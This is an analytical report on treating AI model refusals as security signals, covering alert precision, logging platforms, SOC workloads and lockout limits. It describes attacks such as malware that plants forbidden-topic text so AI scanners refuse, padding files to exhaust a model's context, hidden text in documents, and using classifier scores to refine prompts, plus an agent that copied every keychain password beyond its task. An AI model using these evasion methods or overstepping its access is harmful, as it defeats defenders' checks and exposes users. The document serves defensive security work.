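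Category filters remove refusals that have nothing to do with the company's security. The payroll company could alert on attempts to obtain credentials or defeat the model's rules, and ignore medical questions. This would clearly improve privacy, but it would help less with false alerts because the filter would keep the categories that security staff trigger. If a filter removed 80% of refusals from everyone except the security team and the attackers, precision in the last row of the table would rise only from 16% to 18%.

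The company therefore also needs role-based baselines, which compare people with colleagues who do similar work. If the threshold were seven refusals for the security team and three for everyone else, the rule would flag about 4 ordinary users instead of 26, and precision would be about 56%. Adding the category filter would raise precision to about 93%. These figures assume that the attackers all use ordinary accounts and that the filter keeps every hostile refusal, so a real company should expect worse. They still suggest that the two measures together work much better than the filter alone.

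Linder and colleagues' framework includes a measure of how often legitimate users make a given kind of request, which could help set these baselines. They suggest that a rare type of request is more likely to be malicious. If the measure were applied to each role, a malware question would be unusual from a payroll clerk but not from a security analyst.

Baselines could let an intruder using a security engineer's account collect six refusals without triggering an alert, and such accounts often have wider access than most. The company could keep a lower threshold for these accounts if an alert also required other suspicious activity, such as unusual file access.

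Restricting access to prompts limits the harm from a false alert. The payroll company's sample event leaves out the text of the conversation. An analyst would need a second person's approval to open it, and the system would record who read it and why. Anthropic has adopted similar rules for its own staff. It requires traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, logs all human access to the data, and deletes the data after that period in almost all cases.

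A company still needs such rules even if its provider promises privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes a planned Anthropic system that will store data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and give customers "complete privacy". Employees' prompts would be better protected from Anthropic, but the customer is the employer, so managers could still read them unless the company prevented it.

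### Refusals as a measure of product quality

Many sceptics would still count refusals, but as a fault in the product. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and use that to decide when to switch. When a model refuses during an investigation, the team has to do the work by hand. Bianco recommends having a backup model ready or using one that never refuses. The backup seems safer for most companies, since a model that never refuses would also help an intruder who gained access to it.

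Counting refusals separately can change which model looks best. On the medical licensing questions, Fable 5 scored 79.7% when Okonkwo and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, well behind the other three models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, slightly ahead of them. A hospital that saw only the first score might conclude that the model was bad at medicine, when the classifier's refusals had lowered the score.

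Davidovich and colleagues found a smaller effect on coding work. Without security restrictions, 1.3% of attempts by the five affected models failed because of a refusal. That average would be of little use to a team whose main job was one of the 16 affected tasks. A product team should therefore break its refusal rate down by task and record the model version and date so it can recognise when the provider's classifiers change, but it doesn't need to know which employee made each request.

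## How attackers adapt to visible refusals

Attackers can adapt to what happens to the refusals they trigger, but the precision estimates in the case against alerts assume that they don't. Someone who sees a refusal can use it to improve the next attempt, and someone who knows what causes refusals can provoke one to stop an AI tool from working. A refusal can also reveal something about the material the model was examining.

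### What the sender learns from a refusal

If the intruder in the finance account asks for the payroll password and the assistant replies, "I can't help with that," the intruder learns little except that this wording failed. The reply doesn't show whether the assistant has the password, whether a filter or the model declined, or whether a different wording would get closer to working.

Showing the refusal category gives an attacker slightly more information than showing only whether the request was refused. A request to one of Anthropic's newer models can have seven outcomes: an answer, a refusal in one of five categories, or a refusal with no category. The outcome therefore carries at most 2.8 bits of information (log₂ 7), compared with at most one bit for a plain yes or no. The practical gain is usually smaller, because someone who asks for malware already expects the category to be "cyber".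 An unexpected category is more useful to an attacker, since it shows that some other part of the request triggered the classifier.

Revealing a numerical score is much worse than revealing only that a request was refused. If two refused versions of a request score 0.91 and 0.64, the sender knows that the second is closer to getting through. Pfister and colleagues model an attacker who treats each response as a reward and uses it to improve the next prompt. Kamimura's refusal records and Elastic's Bedrock fields can both hold such scores, so ordinary users shouldn't be able to read either.

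Applications can also leak information by accident. If an application shows an answer word by word and then withdraws it, the user sees roughly where the classifier stopped the answer. Fallback can cause a less obvious leak through timing. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a streamed request before any output, the first words arrive later than usual because they have to come from the fallback model. An attacker might learn to recognise this pause, although ordinary network delays would make it an unreliable clue.

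Hiding the details of a guardrail slows an attack but does not prevent it. The security company Mindgard, working with Lancaster University, found that an outsider can work out from a system's replies whether it has a guardrail and which kinds of content the guardrail covers.

The deployer can log the refusal category, the documents the assistant read and the name of the model, while showing the employee only one plain sentence. Developers have to keep the logged details separate from the user's message themselves, because displaying the `explanation` in Anthropic's sample refusal ("could enable cyber harm") would reveal the category. This separation doesn't help when the deployer is the attacker.

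### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for some refusals, with the stated aim of disrupting attempts to bypass its safeguards "at scale". If a classifier declines a request before the model writes anything, the customer pays when the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for early refusals under "cyber" or "general_harms", or with no category. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category.

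The charge is the model's ordinary rate, so it is small for short requests. Anthropic's sample refusal used 412 input tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 such refusals would cost about $41, which wouldn't stop a serious criminal. If each request included 100,000 tokens of documents, 10,000 refusals would cost $10,000. Anthropic gives no figures on how much the charges deter anyone. Its rate limits may matter more, since every refused request counts towards them, whether or not Anthropic charges for it.

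Early refusals in the "cyber" category are free because harmless security work triggers so many of them. This limits charging as a countermeasure, since that category is the one most likely to involve an attack on a company. The exemption is probably still right, because charging defenders for the classifier's mistakes would be worse.

Billing the deployer works when the deployer is the attacker, but someone else may be probing the safeguards. If an intruder uses a payroll company's assistant to probe the biology classifier, the company pays. An honest developer whose output format contains a "reasoning" field also pays until someone works out why the requests keep failing.

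### Withholding the list of refusal types

Tenable argues that a single refusal often gives attackers "a roadmap" for refining their prompts. It describes some of the refusal types its product recognises, including the "Bold No" and "Empathy", but keeps the rest secret to avoid helping attackers.

"Roadmap" is too strong a word for a reply like "I can't help with that", and Tenable offers no measurements of how much attackers learn from one. Tenable's detector reads the model's reply, which the attacker can already see, so publishing the detector's list wouldn't help attackers much with getting a forbidden answer, though it might help them provoke refusals that the detector misses. Keeping the list off a public web page is therefore reasonable, but customers need enough of it to test the product, and Tenable could give it to them privately.

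### Locking a session after several refusals

Defenders can also learn from repeated refusals, and the best data on how to do so come from a password game that Pfister and colleagues studied. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, about 15,400 players sent 279,675 prompts to a chatbot guarding a password. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three jobs for the chatbot: general conversation, summarising text, or discussing a single topic. They also randomised the order in which players faced the intermediate defences, which made those defences easier to compare.

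The players had many chances to learn from failure. When GPT-4 was a general chatbot with only a short instruction to protect the password, successful players needed an average of 4.7 prompts. Adding a filter for certain words raised the average to 16.4. Combining the filter with a longer instruction and a second model call that checked for attacks raised it to 86.6. This last average is rough because very few players beat the combined defence, but it shows that some people will keep trying through dozens of failures.

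Pfister and colleagues then calculated how many attacks the system would have stopped if it had locked each session after a set number of flagged prompts. They took successful sessions in which the last prompt had got past every defence, then ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences again. With a limit of three flags, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because most of the players had been flagged several times before they found a prompt that worked.

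This strongly supports counting refusals over time. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure of 75%, because the researchers applied the limit to old sessions instead of testing it on live players. Someone who knew about the limit might experiment more cautiously or open a new chat after two refusals. An office assistant would have to count refusals by account rather than by conversation, but an intruder with ten stolen accounts could still get 20 refusals before reaching the limit on any of them.

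The effect on ordinary users depends heavily on what they ask. Everyone in the game was an attacker, so the researchers represented honest users with 1,000 general chatbot requests and 60 harmless requests written to look suspicious, such as one asking for good ways to protect a password. They detected refusals with simple phrase matching. For GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly flagged 1.9% of the general requests and 26.3% of the suspicious-looking ones.

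If each request has an independent chance of a false flag, as the researchers assumed, a limit of three works very differently for the two groups:

| Ten requests in one session | Chance of a false flag on each | Chance of a wrongful lockout |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1.9% | Less than 0.1% |
| Harmless questions that look suspicious | 26.3% | About 51% |

Staff using an IT support assistant might ask almost ten suspicious-looking questions in a row, though few people would do so in other settings. A payroll employee who has forgotten her login would be especially likely to look suspicious, since most of her questions would contain the word "password".

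Pfister and colleagues suggest choosing the limit with a weighted score:

score = (1 − λ) × share of attackers who fail + λ × share of honest sessions that finish without a lockout

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer values convenience relative to security. At λ = 0.4, the best limit for the combined defence was two flags, even with the suspicious-looking requests. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but a company still has to choose λ, and the first term is of little use without a realistic sample of attackers.

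When an account reaches the refusal limit, the application could ask the user to log in again with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This would take an employee who would otherwise be locked out a minute, and it might stop an intruder who has only her password. For an office assistant, it seems a better first response than blocking the account.

### Malware that tries to make scanners refuse

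Refusals have so far been an obstacle for the attacker, but in June 2026 researchers found malware whose author wanted a model to refuse. It belonged to a new wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads itself) that infects packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Cohen (2026) describes the sample in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, written for the software security company JFrog.

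Many development teams ask a language model to read a suspicious package before they install it. Models can often spot scrambled code that fixed rules miss. The Shai-Hulud sample was mostly conventional, with a scrambled program set to run automatically during installation. But its author had put a plain English passage at the top of the file, written to resemble a request that models are trained to refuse.

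Attackers usually plant text in a file to persuade the scanner that the file is safe. This passage could instead work by making the scanner refuse to continue. The scanner would then return no verdict, which a badly designed system might treat as a clean result.

The JFrog team gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
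| Gemini, through the API | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, running locally | Identified the malware and the planted text |

The results depended on whether a guardrail stood between the model and the user, not on how well each model read code. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis, noting the scrambled code and the planted text, before the guardrail replaced it with a refusal. Anthropic's advice to discard partial output makes sense for an answer to a user, but a scanner that streams its responses could reasonably keep the fragment as an unconfirmed lead for the next check.

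The test covered one file under June's settings, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is generally a safer scanner than Claude. The two Gemini results are more useful to a buyer, because a company that tried the file in Gemini's chatbot and then built its scanner on the API would have had a false sense of security.

Ferreira (2026) reported a similar trick in the Hades malware campaign three days before Cohen's article, in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. By the end of August, the trick had also appeared in an attack linked to the war in Ukraine, which Markovic (2026) covered for the news site Help Net Security in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

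The security company ESET found that case and named the technique GuardBreaker. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 had used a script to download further malware onto a target's computer. The script contained a decoy request in a comment. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so the decoy made sense only if the group expected an AI system to read the script. The group had also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks, so the decoy looks like an extension of its usual habits.

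ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt, and neither ESET nor JFrog names a company whose scanner let the malware through. JFrog's test shows that the trick can make some models refuse, but not whether it has caused a real infection. That would depend on what the victim's software did after the refusal.

Attackers can also silence a scanner without triggering a refusal. ESET mentions an npm package whose author filled the main file with tens of thousands of repetitions of one phrase, apparently so that the model would reach its reading limit before the malicious part. Fetterman (2026) grouped such methods under the name "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written in October for Cisco's Talos research group.

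### Treating a refusal as "not cleared"

The main remedy is for the scanner to fail closed, treating a missing or refused answer as "not cleared". The formats that providers use make it easy to get this wrong. For example, a scanner that searched one of Anthropic's empty refusals for the word "malicious" would find nothing and might approve the file.

A safer rule has a separate branch for silence:

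```text
if the AI scanner reports malware:
    quarantine the file

else if the AI scanner refuses, returns nothing or stops early:
    mark the file "unchecked" and hold it
    raise the file's risk score
    run fixed detection rules and open the file in a sandbox
    if the result is still unclear, send it to an analyst

else:
    release the file only if the fixed rules also find nothing
```

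Fixed rules and sandboxes have no safety training for attackers to exploit. A sandbox is an isolated computer where suspicious programs can run without doing damage. Cohen lists several signs in the Shai-Hulud package that could be found without AI. For instance, the package ran a program during installation, although it was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything.

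A second model can also help. ESET recommends combining several models with other kinds of analysis, and never letting one model alone decide that code is safe. Bianco's advice to keep a backup model for incident work also applies to scanning. But two models with similar guardrails may both refuse, so the second check should differ from the first as much as possible.

Asking an ordinary safety classifier whether the refused result was acceptable would also be a mistake, because the classifier may learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that, in two training datasets for such classifiers, replies to harmful prompts were almost always labeled "unharmful" if they contained refusal wording.

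Cohen also recommends clearly marking where the file begins and ends in the prompt and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. That should help against planted commands. It may do little here, because a forbidden subject can still trigger a guardrail that reads the whole input, despite the markers and instructions.

The refusal should raise the file's risk score because honest programmers rarely have a reason to include text that triggers one. Suppose a company scans 10,000 packages, of which 10 are malicious and 5 of those contain text that makes the scanner refuse. If the scanner also refuses 0.5% of the harmless packages, the company gets about 55 refusals, and 5 of them, or 9%, are malicious. That rate is too low to justify waking an analyst at night, but it is about 90 times the rate among all the packages, and a sandbox can check the 55 files automatically.

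A false alarm about a package uses some computer time and causes a short delay, while a false alarm about an employee takes an analyst's attention and may expose a private question. A company can therefore act on a single refused file even if it waits for several refusals before looking at an employee's account.

### Could attackers flood the SOC with refusals?

Once a security team relies on refusals, an attacker might try to produce so many that the team misses a real intrusion. JFrog and ESET report no case of this in their accounts of these campaigns. ESET does warn of a related possibility, that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay.

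An attacker could flood the payroll company's SOC with refusals by emailing 500 employees a document with hidden text that makes the assistant refuse whenever anyone asks for a summary. If each employee tries three times, the SOC gets 1,500 refusals. In an office with 1,000 ordinary refusals a week, as in the earlier example, that would more than double the weekly total in a morning, and all 500 employees would reach a limit of three.

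The sample rule from the payroll company would cope fairly well with a flood of refusals, because it raises an alert only when unusual access follows them. Grouping by `documents_read`, as with the poisoned invoice, would also give the SOC one case instead of 500. The group should include only refusals that the document caused, because otherwise an intruder could ask for passwords during the flood and have those refusals filed with the rest.

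Automatic lockouts, such as the one HiddenLayer offers, would make the same attack much worse. If the company had adopted a limit of three refusals per account, the attacker could have shut 500 employees out of the assistant with one email. A lockout should therefore count only refusals that appear to come from the user's own messages.

A flood could also push the fallback model to its rate limit, in which case, Anthropic warns, the API returns the original refusal instead of trying again. A scanner that depended on fallback could then start leaving files unchecked just when an attacker was sending a lot of them. If the scanner failed closed, it would hold those files in a long queue, which is annoying but much better than releasing them.

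### What a refusal can reveal about the material

A refusal can also reveal something about the data the model can access. If the payroll assistant replies, "I'm not allowed to share the database password," the intruder learns that the assistant probably has it. The reply "I can't help with passwords" reveals less, provided the assistant also gives it when it has no password. Web servers have a similar problem, and the HTTP standard lets them return 404 ("not found") to hide that a forbidden file exists.

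A user asked one of the Gandalf chatbots whether it would confirm a correct password guess, and the chatbot declined to play guessing games. A filter that blocked only replies containing the real password would be less safe, because the block itself could confirm that a guess was right.

The same effect might help defenders find faults in software. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* proposed "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which guardrails meant to stop models from helping attackers can also point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. Suppose a developer asks a model to review 200 functions in the payroll software, and a cybersecurity classifier refuses only one. The refusal doesn't prove that the function is faulty, but it may be a good reason to check it first.

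How well this works depends on whether classifiers refuse vulnerable code more often than harmless code, and it is doubtful that they do so consistently. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps and recorded which runs included a refusal by a provider's safeguards. Opus 4.8 had at least one refusal in 24 of 96 runs and Opus 5 in 42 of 99, both using Anthropic's Claude Code. Three other models, using a different agent program called OpenCode, had none in 276 runs, so a company relying on refusals to find flaws would have found none with those models.

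The two Claude models also differed in when they met refusals:

| Attack being tested | Opus 4.8 runs with a refusal | Opus 5 runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Another app on the same phone | 21 of 52 (40%) | 22 of 52 (42%) |
| An attacker connecting remotely | 3 of 44 (7%) | 20 of 47 (43%) |

The kind of attack made a large difference for Opus 4.8 but almost none for Opus 5. Neither result shows whether a refusal pointed to the right piece of code, because *MobileCybench* counted a run once if it contained any refusal. A fair test of CrowdStrike's idea would run vulnerable functions and their repaired versions through the classifier, then compare the refusal rates. If the classifier reacted mainly to words like "exploit" in the request, the rates would be about the same.

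Refusals could help both attackers and defenders find vulnerable code, even if they are an imperfect clue. An attacker who can read a company's refusal log might find "cyber" refusals next to particular source files and examine those files first. The company should protect the log as carefully as it protects a list of known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

### Who should see how much

A sensible division gives each party the detail it can act on and keeps back what would mostly help someone improve an attack:

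| Detail | Person making the request | Deployer's log | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a refusal occurred, and where to get help | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the request reached it |
| Broad category | Only when it helps fix a harmless request | Yes | Yes |
| Document that caused the refusal | File name | Yes | Only if needed to investigate |
| The deployer's own rule and detector score | No | Yes, with restricted access | No |
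| The provider's score, threshold and matched text | No | No | Yes |
| Links between accounts at different companies | No | Only a warning if affected | Yes |

Whether to send deployers the refusal category is the hardest of these decisions. Some deployers are attackers, and they will see whatever the provider sends. But they learn little from the label "cyber", while an honest SOC can use it to separate possible attacks from medical questions. The benefit to honest deployers seems clearly larger. Anthropic has made the same choice by returning categories and charging for some of the refusals.

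A dishonest customer could use the provider's score to steer each new attempt. An honest analyst might find the score useful, but could usually decide what to do from the category, the conversation and the account's other activity. Providers could share scores with vetted customers, but should probably still use a few broad bands, since an exact score such as 0.91 would be more useful for refining attacks than for investigating them.

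Users deserve more than a blank refusal. The locked-out payroll employee needs to know that the assistant can't give her a password and that she can reset her login through the staff portal. An intruder would learn nothing useful from that message. A developer who triggers "reasoning_extraction" needs to see the category, because Anthropic has no recommended fallback for it and the developer has to change the prompt.

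When a model refuses a request from a program, the refusal needs to be unambiguous. A package scanner can't interpret a polite apology, and a vague message could cause it to release a dangerous file. The scanner should receive an explicit "unchecked" result that is distinct from "clean", even if the reason for the refusal stays in a log that the file's author will never see.

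## What organisations log and act on in practice

A refusal category helps a deployer only if the deployer saves it, sends it to the SOC and has someone free to look at it. Amazon and Anthropic keep their detailed logs off by default, and the ready-made security feeds consist largely of administrative events. SOCs already leave many alerts uninvestigated.

### What the platforms record

Amazon Bedrock can keep a nearly complete record of refusals. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, invocation logging is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, Bedrock saves the full request and response for each supported call, along with the cloud identity that made it. The response includes the stop reason and the model's text, so the log would capture classifier refusals as well as the six payroll refusals written in ordinary prose.

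The logging setting covers one AWS region at a time, so a company whose assistant runs in two regions has to enable it twice. It also covers only calls through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. If a developer moved the assistant to `bedrock-mantle`, another Bedrock endpoint, its refusals would stop reaching the log even though the logging settings had not changed.

Callers can add their own tags to each log entry. AWS's sample tags entries with a team name and an environment. The payroll company could add the employee's account ID, so that refusals no longer all appear under one service identity.

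An intruder with enough access to the cloud account could also switch the logging off. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces an Elastic rule that raises an alert when someone deletes or changes the logging configuration, so it only helps companies that have already turned logging on.

Anthropic's main audit record, the Activity Feed, contains almost nothing about refusals. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists 645 event types, including an administrator removing a colleague's profile picture or closing a staff survey early. None of them records a refusal by Claude or by one of Anthropic's classifiers.

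The feed also covers only activity after the customer first enables the Compliance API, the interface that supplies it, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. A company that enables the API after finding a stolen account won't see what the intruder did before then. Claude for Government customers get a feed by default, but Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes that feed's contents as administrative activity, such as sign-ins and role changes.

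Companies whose staff use Claude directly, through Claude Enterprise, can also retrieve the conversations. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that session transcripts include prompts and the text of replies, so a company could run a refusal detector over them. The list of contents doesn't mention a stop reason, so classifier refusals may be harder to recognise. For applications built on Anthropic's API, such as the payroll assistant, the Compliance API shows administrative events like the creation of a key, but no prompts or replies.

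Users can also delete evidence. If someone deletes a chat in Claude's own app, the Compliance API still shows that the chat and its messages existed, but not what they contained. An intruder could ask for the payroll password six times, be refused each time, and then delete the chat. The company would have the text only if it had already copied it, so fetching transcripts after an alert may be too late.

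The closest thing to a refusal in the Activity Feed is a denial under the customer's own rules. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature, available only for Claude Enterprise, in which Anthropic sends each prompt to a server run by the customer or its security vendor. The server allows or denies the prompt before Claude sees it, and the feed records every denial. One forbidden message can produce several denials, because Anthropic sends the whole conversation again with each new prompt.

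A company could instead have the server approve everything and archive the conversations. This would capture most refusals, but slightly late, because the server receives each prompt before Claude answers it. The server would get the sixth payroll refusal only if the person sent a seventh message.

Anthropic offers separate OpenTelemetry feeds for Claude Code (its coding tool), Cowork (its office assistant) and the API, which stream activity to the customer's own systems. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* says that customers have to switch on the Claude Code feed and that its traces omit the text of prompts by default. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says that the Cowork feed can include prompts, API requests, tool use and errors. Before relying on any of these feeds, a company should trigger a refusal on purpose and check what reaches its systems.

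Developers can also add OpenTelemetry to their own applications. The setup in Cribl's *Instrument Anthropic Applications with OpenTelemetry* by default records the stop reason but no text, which is enough to find classifier refusals but not the six payroll refusals.

OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT is its Compliance Platform, which Enterprise and Edu customers can connect to a SIEM. In December 2025, OpenAI added logs of administrative changes, sign-ins and Codex use, according to its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide to copying the data elsewhere, lists a separate log of conversation messages and says that Fivetran can fetch only the last 30 days of it. Those messages should include refusals written as ordinary text, but a company that starts an investigation two months after the event will need its own copy.

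The ChatGPT logs don't cover applications that a company builds on OpenAI's API. Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, points this out because its own product reads the ChatGPT logs and misses those applications. A company might therefore have a good record of what employees type into ChatGPT but no record of what they type into a payroll assistant it built on the API.

| Record | What the customer has to do | What it shows about a refusal |
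|---|---|---|
| Bedrock invocation log | Turn it on in each region | Stop reason and full text |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Enable the Compliance API | Only denials by the customer's own server |
| Claude Enterprise transcripts | Enable the Compliance API and fetch them | Text of the reply, unless the user deleted it |
| ChatGPT conversation log | Buy Enterprise or Edu and collect the log | Probably the text of the reply |
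| OpenTelemetry in the company's own application | Add it to the code | Stop reason, with text only by choice |

Buying a model through a cloud company can add another format. Google Cloud applies a filter for suspected child sexual abuse images to requests for Anthropic's models. Its *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows that a blocked request returns status 200 with a Google-style `promptFeedback` field. A rule that looks for Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason would miss the block. The sample response misspells the reason as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT", so a rule should probably accept both spellings.

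### What reaches the SOC

A ready-made connection between an AI service and a SIEM can make the SOC's view of the service seem more complete than it is. CrowdStrike announced such a connection for Claude on 21 May 2026. *New Claude Integration Brings Audit Data into the Falcon Platform* (CrowdStrike, 2026) lists four kinds of data (authentication events, user activity logs, administrative changes and API usage) but doesn't mention refusals.

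These data are still useful. If someone signed in to the finance employee's Claude account from an unfamiliar country and then created an API key, the SOC could see the two events together. One of CrowdStrike's examples includes "sensitive AI queries", which would require some information about what users asked, but the announcement doesn't give the source of that information. A buyer who wants to see refusals would need to ask CrowdStrike whether the integration collects transcripts or only the Activity Feed.

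Connectors can also leave out the most relevant log. Splunk's add-on for OpenAI's compliance data lets customers choose among audit, app, app-authentication and Codex logs, but it doesn't offer the conversation log. A company that relied on the add-on alone would receive ChatGPT events but no conversations in which to find a refusal.

An event that reaches the SIEM may not create any work for an analyst. Nightfall's *Policy incidents*, documentation for a data-protection product, says that administrative events from Claude go into an audit log and on to the SIEM but never appear as incidents. This is sensible for routine logins, and it would also suit most refusals, as long as a correlation rule can find them later.

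### How many alerts analysts investigate

Security teams may never investigate an alert in their queue. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, a seller of AI tools for investigating alerts. On average, respondents' organisations left about 28% of alerts uninvestigated, with a median of 22%.

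In the same survey, 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later "proved material", which Kohgadai defines as having risked customer data exposure, system downtime or business disruption. That definition includes near misses, so the survey doesn't show that 60% of organisations suffered a breach this way. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026), a press report, presents the risk as something that happened, saying that such alerts became incidents "exposing customer data".

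Other surveys give higher figures:

- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a study by the Ponemon Institute. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned it.
- Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% of alerts go "unaddressed", from a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the security vendor Vectra AI.
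- Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because an analyst might address an alert by closing it without investigating. Prophet Security, Crogl and Vectra AI all sell products to overloaded teams. The SANS figure is the only one here not backed by a vendor, and it is consistent with the others. These surveys cover security alerts in general, so they can't show how analysts treat refusals, but they do show that a new kind of alert would usually compete with a backlog for analysts' attention.

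Kohgadai's workload figures can be used to estimate how much analyst time refusal alerts would take. The median organisation in the survey receives roughly 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation takes about 45 minutes. In the earlier precision example, alerting on every refusal produced 1,060 alerts a week, or about 150 a day. Investigating all of them would take 795 hours, the full working week of 20 analysts. The rule that flagged only people with three refusals produced about 10 cases, or seven and a half hours of work.

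Many of the 1,060 alerts would take much less than 45 minutes to dismiss. Even at five minutes each, they would occupy more than two full-time analysts, and 18% of the organisations in the survey have fewer than five analysts. A SOC that small could reasonably try the three-refusal rule but not an alert for every refusal.

Too many alerts can also lead a company to turn off other detection rules. In the Prophet survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Kohgadai notes that removing a rule that never finds anything can be good engineering. But if a noisy refusal rule led a team to turn off a better one, the company would be less safe than before.

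### What AI-related alerts turn out to be

The security company Intezer reported that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June and that 94.1% of them were noise (Fishbein, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, 25 August 2026). Most of the alerts came from ordinary security tools reacting to what AI software did on employees' computers. The figures are not about refusals, so they don't show whether refusal alerts are worth reading.

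Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from "numerous" organisations, of which about 73,000, or 0.43%, were AI-related. Applied to that total, the percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Category | Fishbein's definition | Share | Approximate alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A real exposure, but not a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
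| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

The growth figure is less clear. Fishbein uses 685% for the increase in both the number of these alerts and their share of all alerts, but the two would grow equally only if the total number of alerts stayed level. An increase of 685% is also almost an eightfold rise, while Fishbein writes in the article's conclusion that the number grew 18-fold in six months. The longer period may explain the difference, but the lower figure is safer because Fishbein chose February to June for its stable reporting across regions.

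A few customers may also have strongly affected the results. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts. The detection flagged a Windows program as a tool for moving through a network, when a developer's coding agent was only setting up its working environment.

Fishbein also reports that an automated system suppressed 81.7% of the alerts without showing them to an analyst and escalated 5.4%, about 3,900, to a person. It judged 79.8% benign. Since Fishbein classed 94.1% as noise, the system must have rated at least 14.3% of the alerts, more than 10,000, as suspicious or malicious when Fishbein considered them harmless. Its verdicts were therefore less reliable than the high suppression rate suggests.

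The 94.1% figure is not a good estimate of the false-alarm rate for refusals, because many of the false alarms came from old rules with a specific fault. For example, several customers' security tools flagged the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app as ransomware. A refusal rule would have different faults, such as alerting on medical questions.

The examples better illustrate what a refusal alert would miss. The genuine attacks that Fishbein describes were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, including an invitation to a fake OpenAI summit. Nobody had asked a model for anything, so there was no refusal to detect. In one of the security risks, an agent that needed a single token copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file. In another, a program opened a tunnel from a computer to the public internet. Neither program refused, which supports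 the sceptics' view that a SOC should monitor what AI systems do before it monitors what they decline.

Fishbein also notes that AI tools act with the user's credentials, so an alert about an agent's action names the user even if the user didn't know about the action. If an agent asked the payroll assistant for a password without being told to, the refusal would probably also appear under the employee's name. Fishbein suggests running AI tools in isolated environments, partly to make the agent's behaviour easier to distinguish from the user's.

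### Has a refusal exposed an attack?

None of several well-documented cases shows a company catching an intruder through a refusal. The Medicare breach involved no refusal, OpenAI didn't explain what first drew its attention to the Russian-speaking malware group, and the refusal in the Hugging Face case only slowed the investigators down. A company that did catch an intruder this way might never publish the fact, so the lack of an example here is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

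The closest thing to a measured comparison is the replay of the Gandalf password game, but it tested automatic lockouts, not alerts to analysts. It can't show whether refusal alerts would help analysts find more intruders when they already have login records, file-access alerts and other SIEM data.

A randomised trial could answer that question:

1. Several companies log every refusal by their assistants, including those in ordinary text, and run the same refusal rule over all accounts.
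2. Testers stage attacks from ordinary employee accounts. Some ask for credentials directly, some plant instructions in documents, and some use requests that the model is likely to answer.
3. For each attack, a computer randomly decides whether the SOC receives refusal alerts about the accounts involved. The SOC receives all its other alerts as usual, and neither the testers nor the analysts know about the assignment in advance.
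4. The researchers compare how many attacks the SOC detects before the testers reach their target, and how long detection takes.

The staged attacks must include some that the model answers. If every one caused a refusal, the trial would greatly overstate the value of refusal alerts.

The trial would also need many attacks. Suppose a SOC detects 40% of them in time and refusal alerts raise this to 60%. The researchers would need about 100 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the 5% significance level. They would need about 390 in each group to find an improvement from 40% to 50%. One company could hardly stage 780 attacks without its analysts noticing, so several companies would have to share the work.

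Staged attacks can measure detection but not the burden of false alarms. To measure that burden, the companies would apply the same random split to ordinary accounts, then count the hours analysts spent on refusal alerts and the number of innocent employees whose conversations they read. Someone outside the SOC should review the withheld alerts each day and pass on any that look serious, so that the companies do not ignore a possible break-in for the sake of the experiment.

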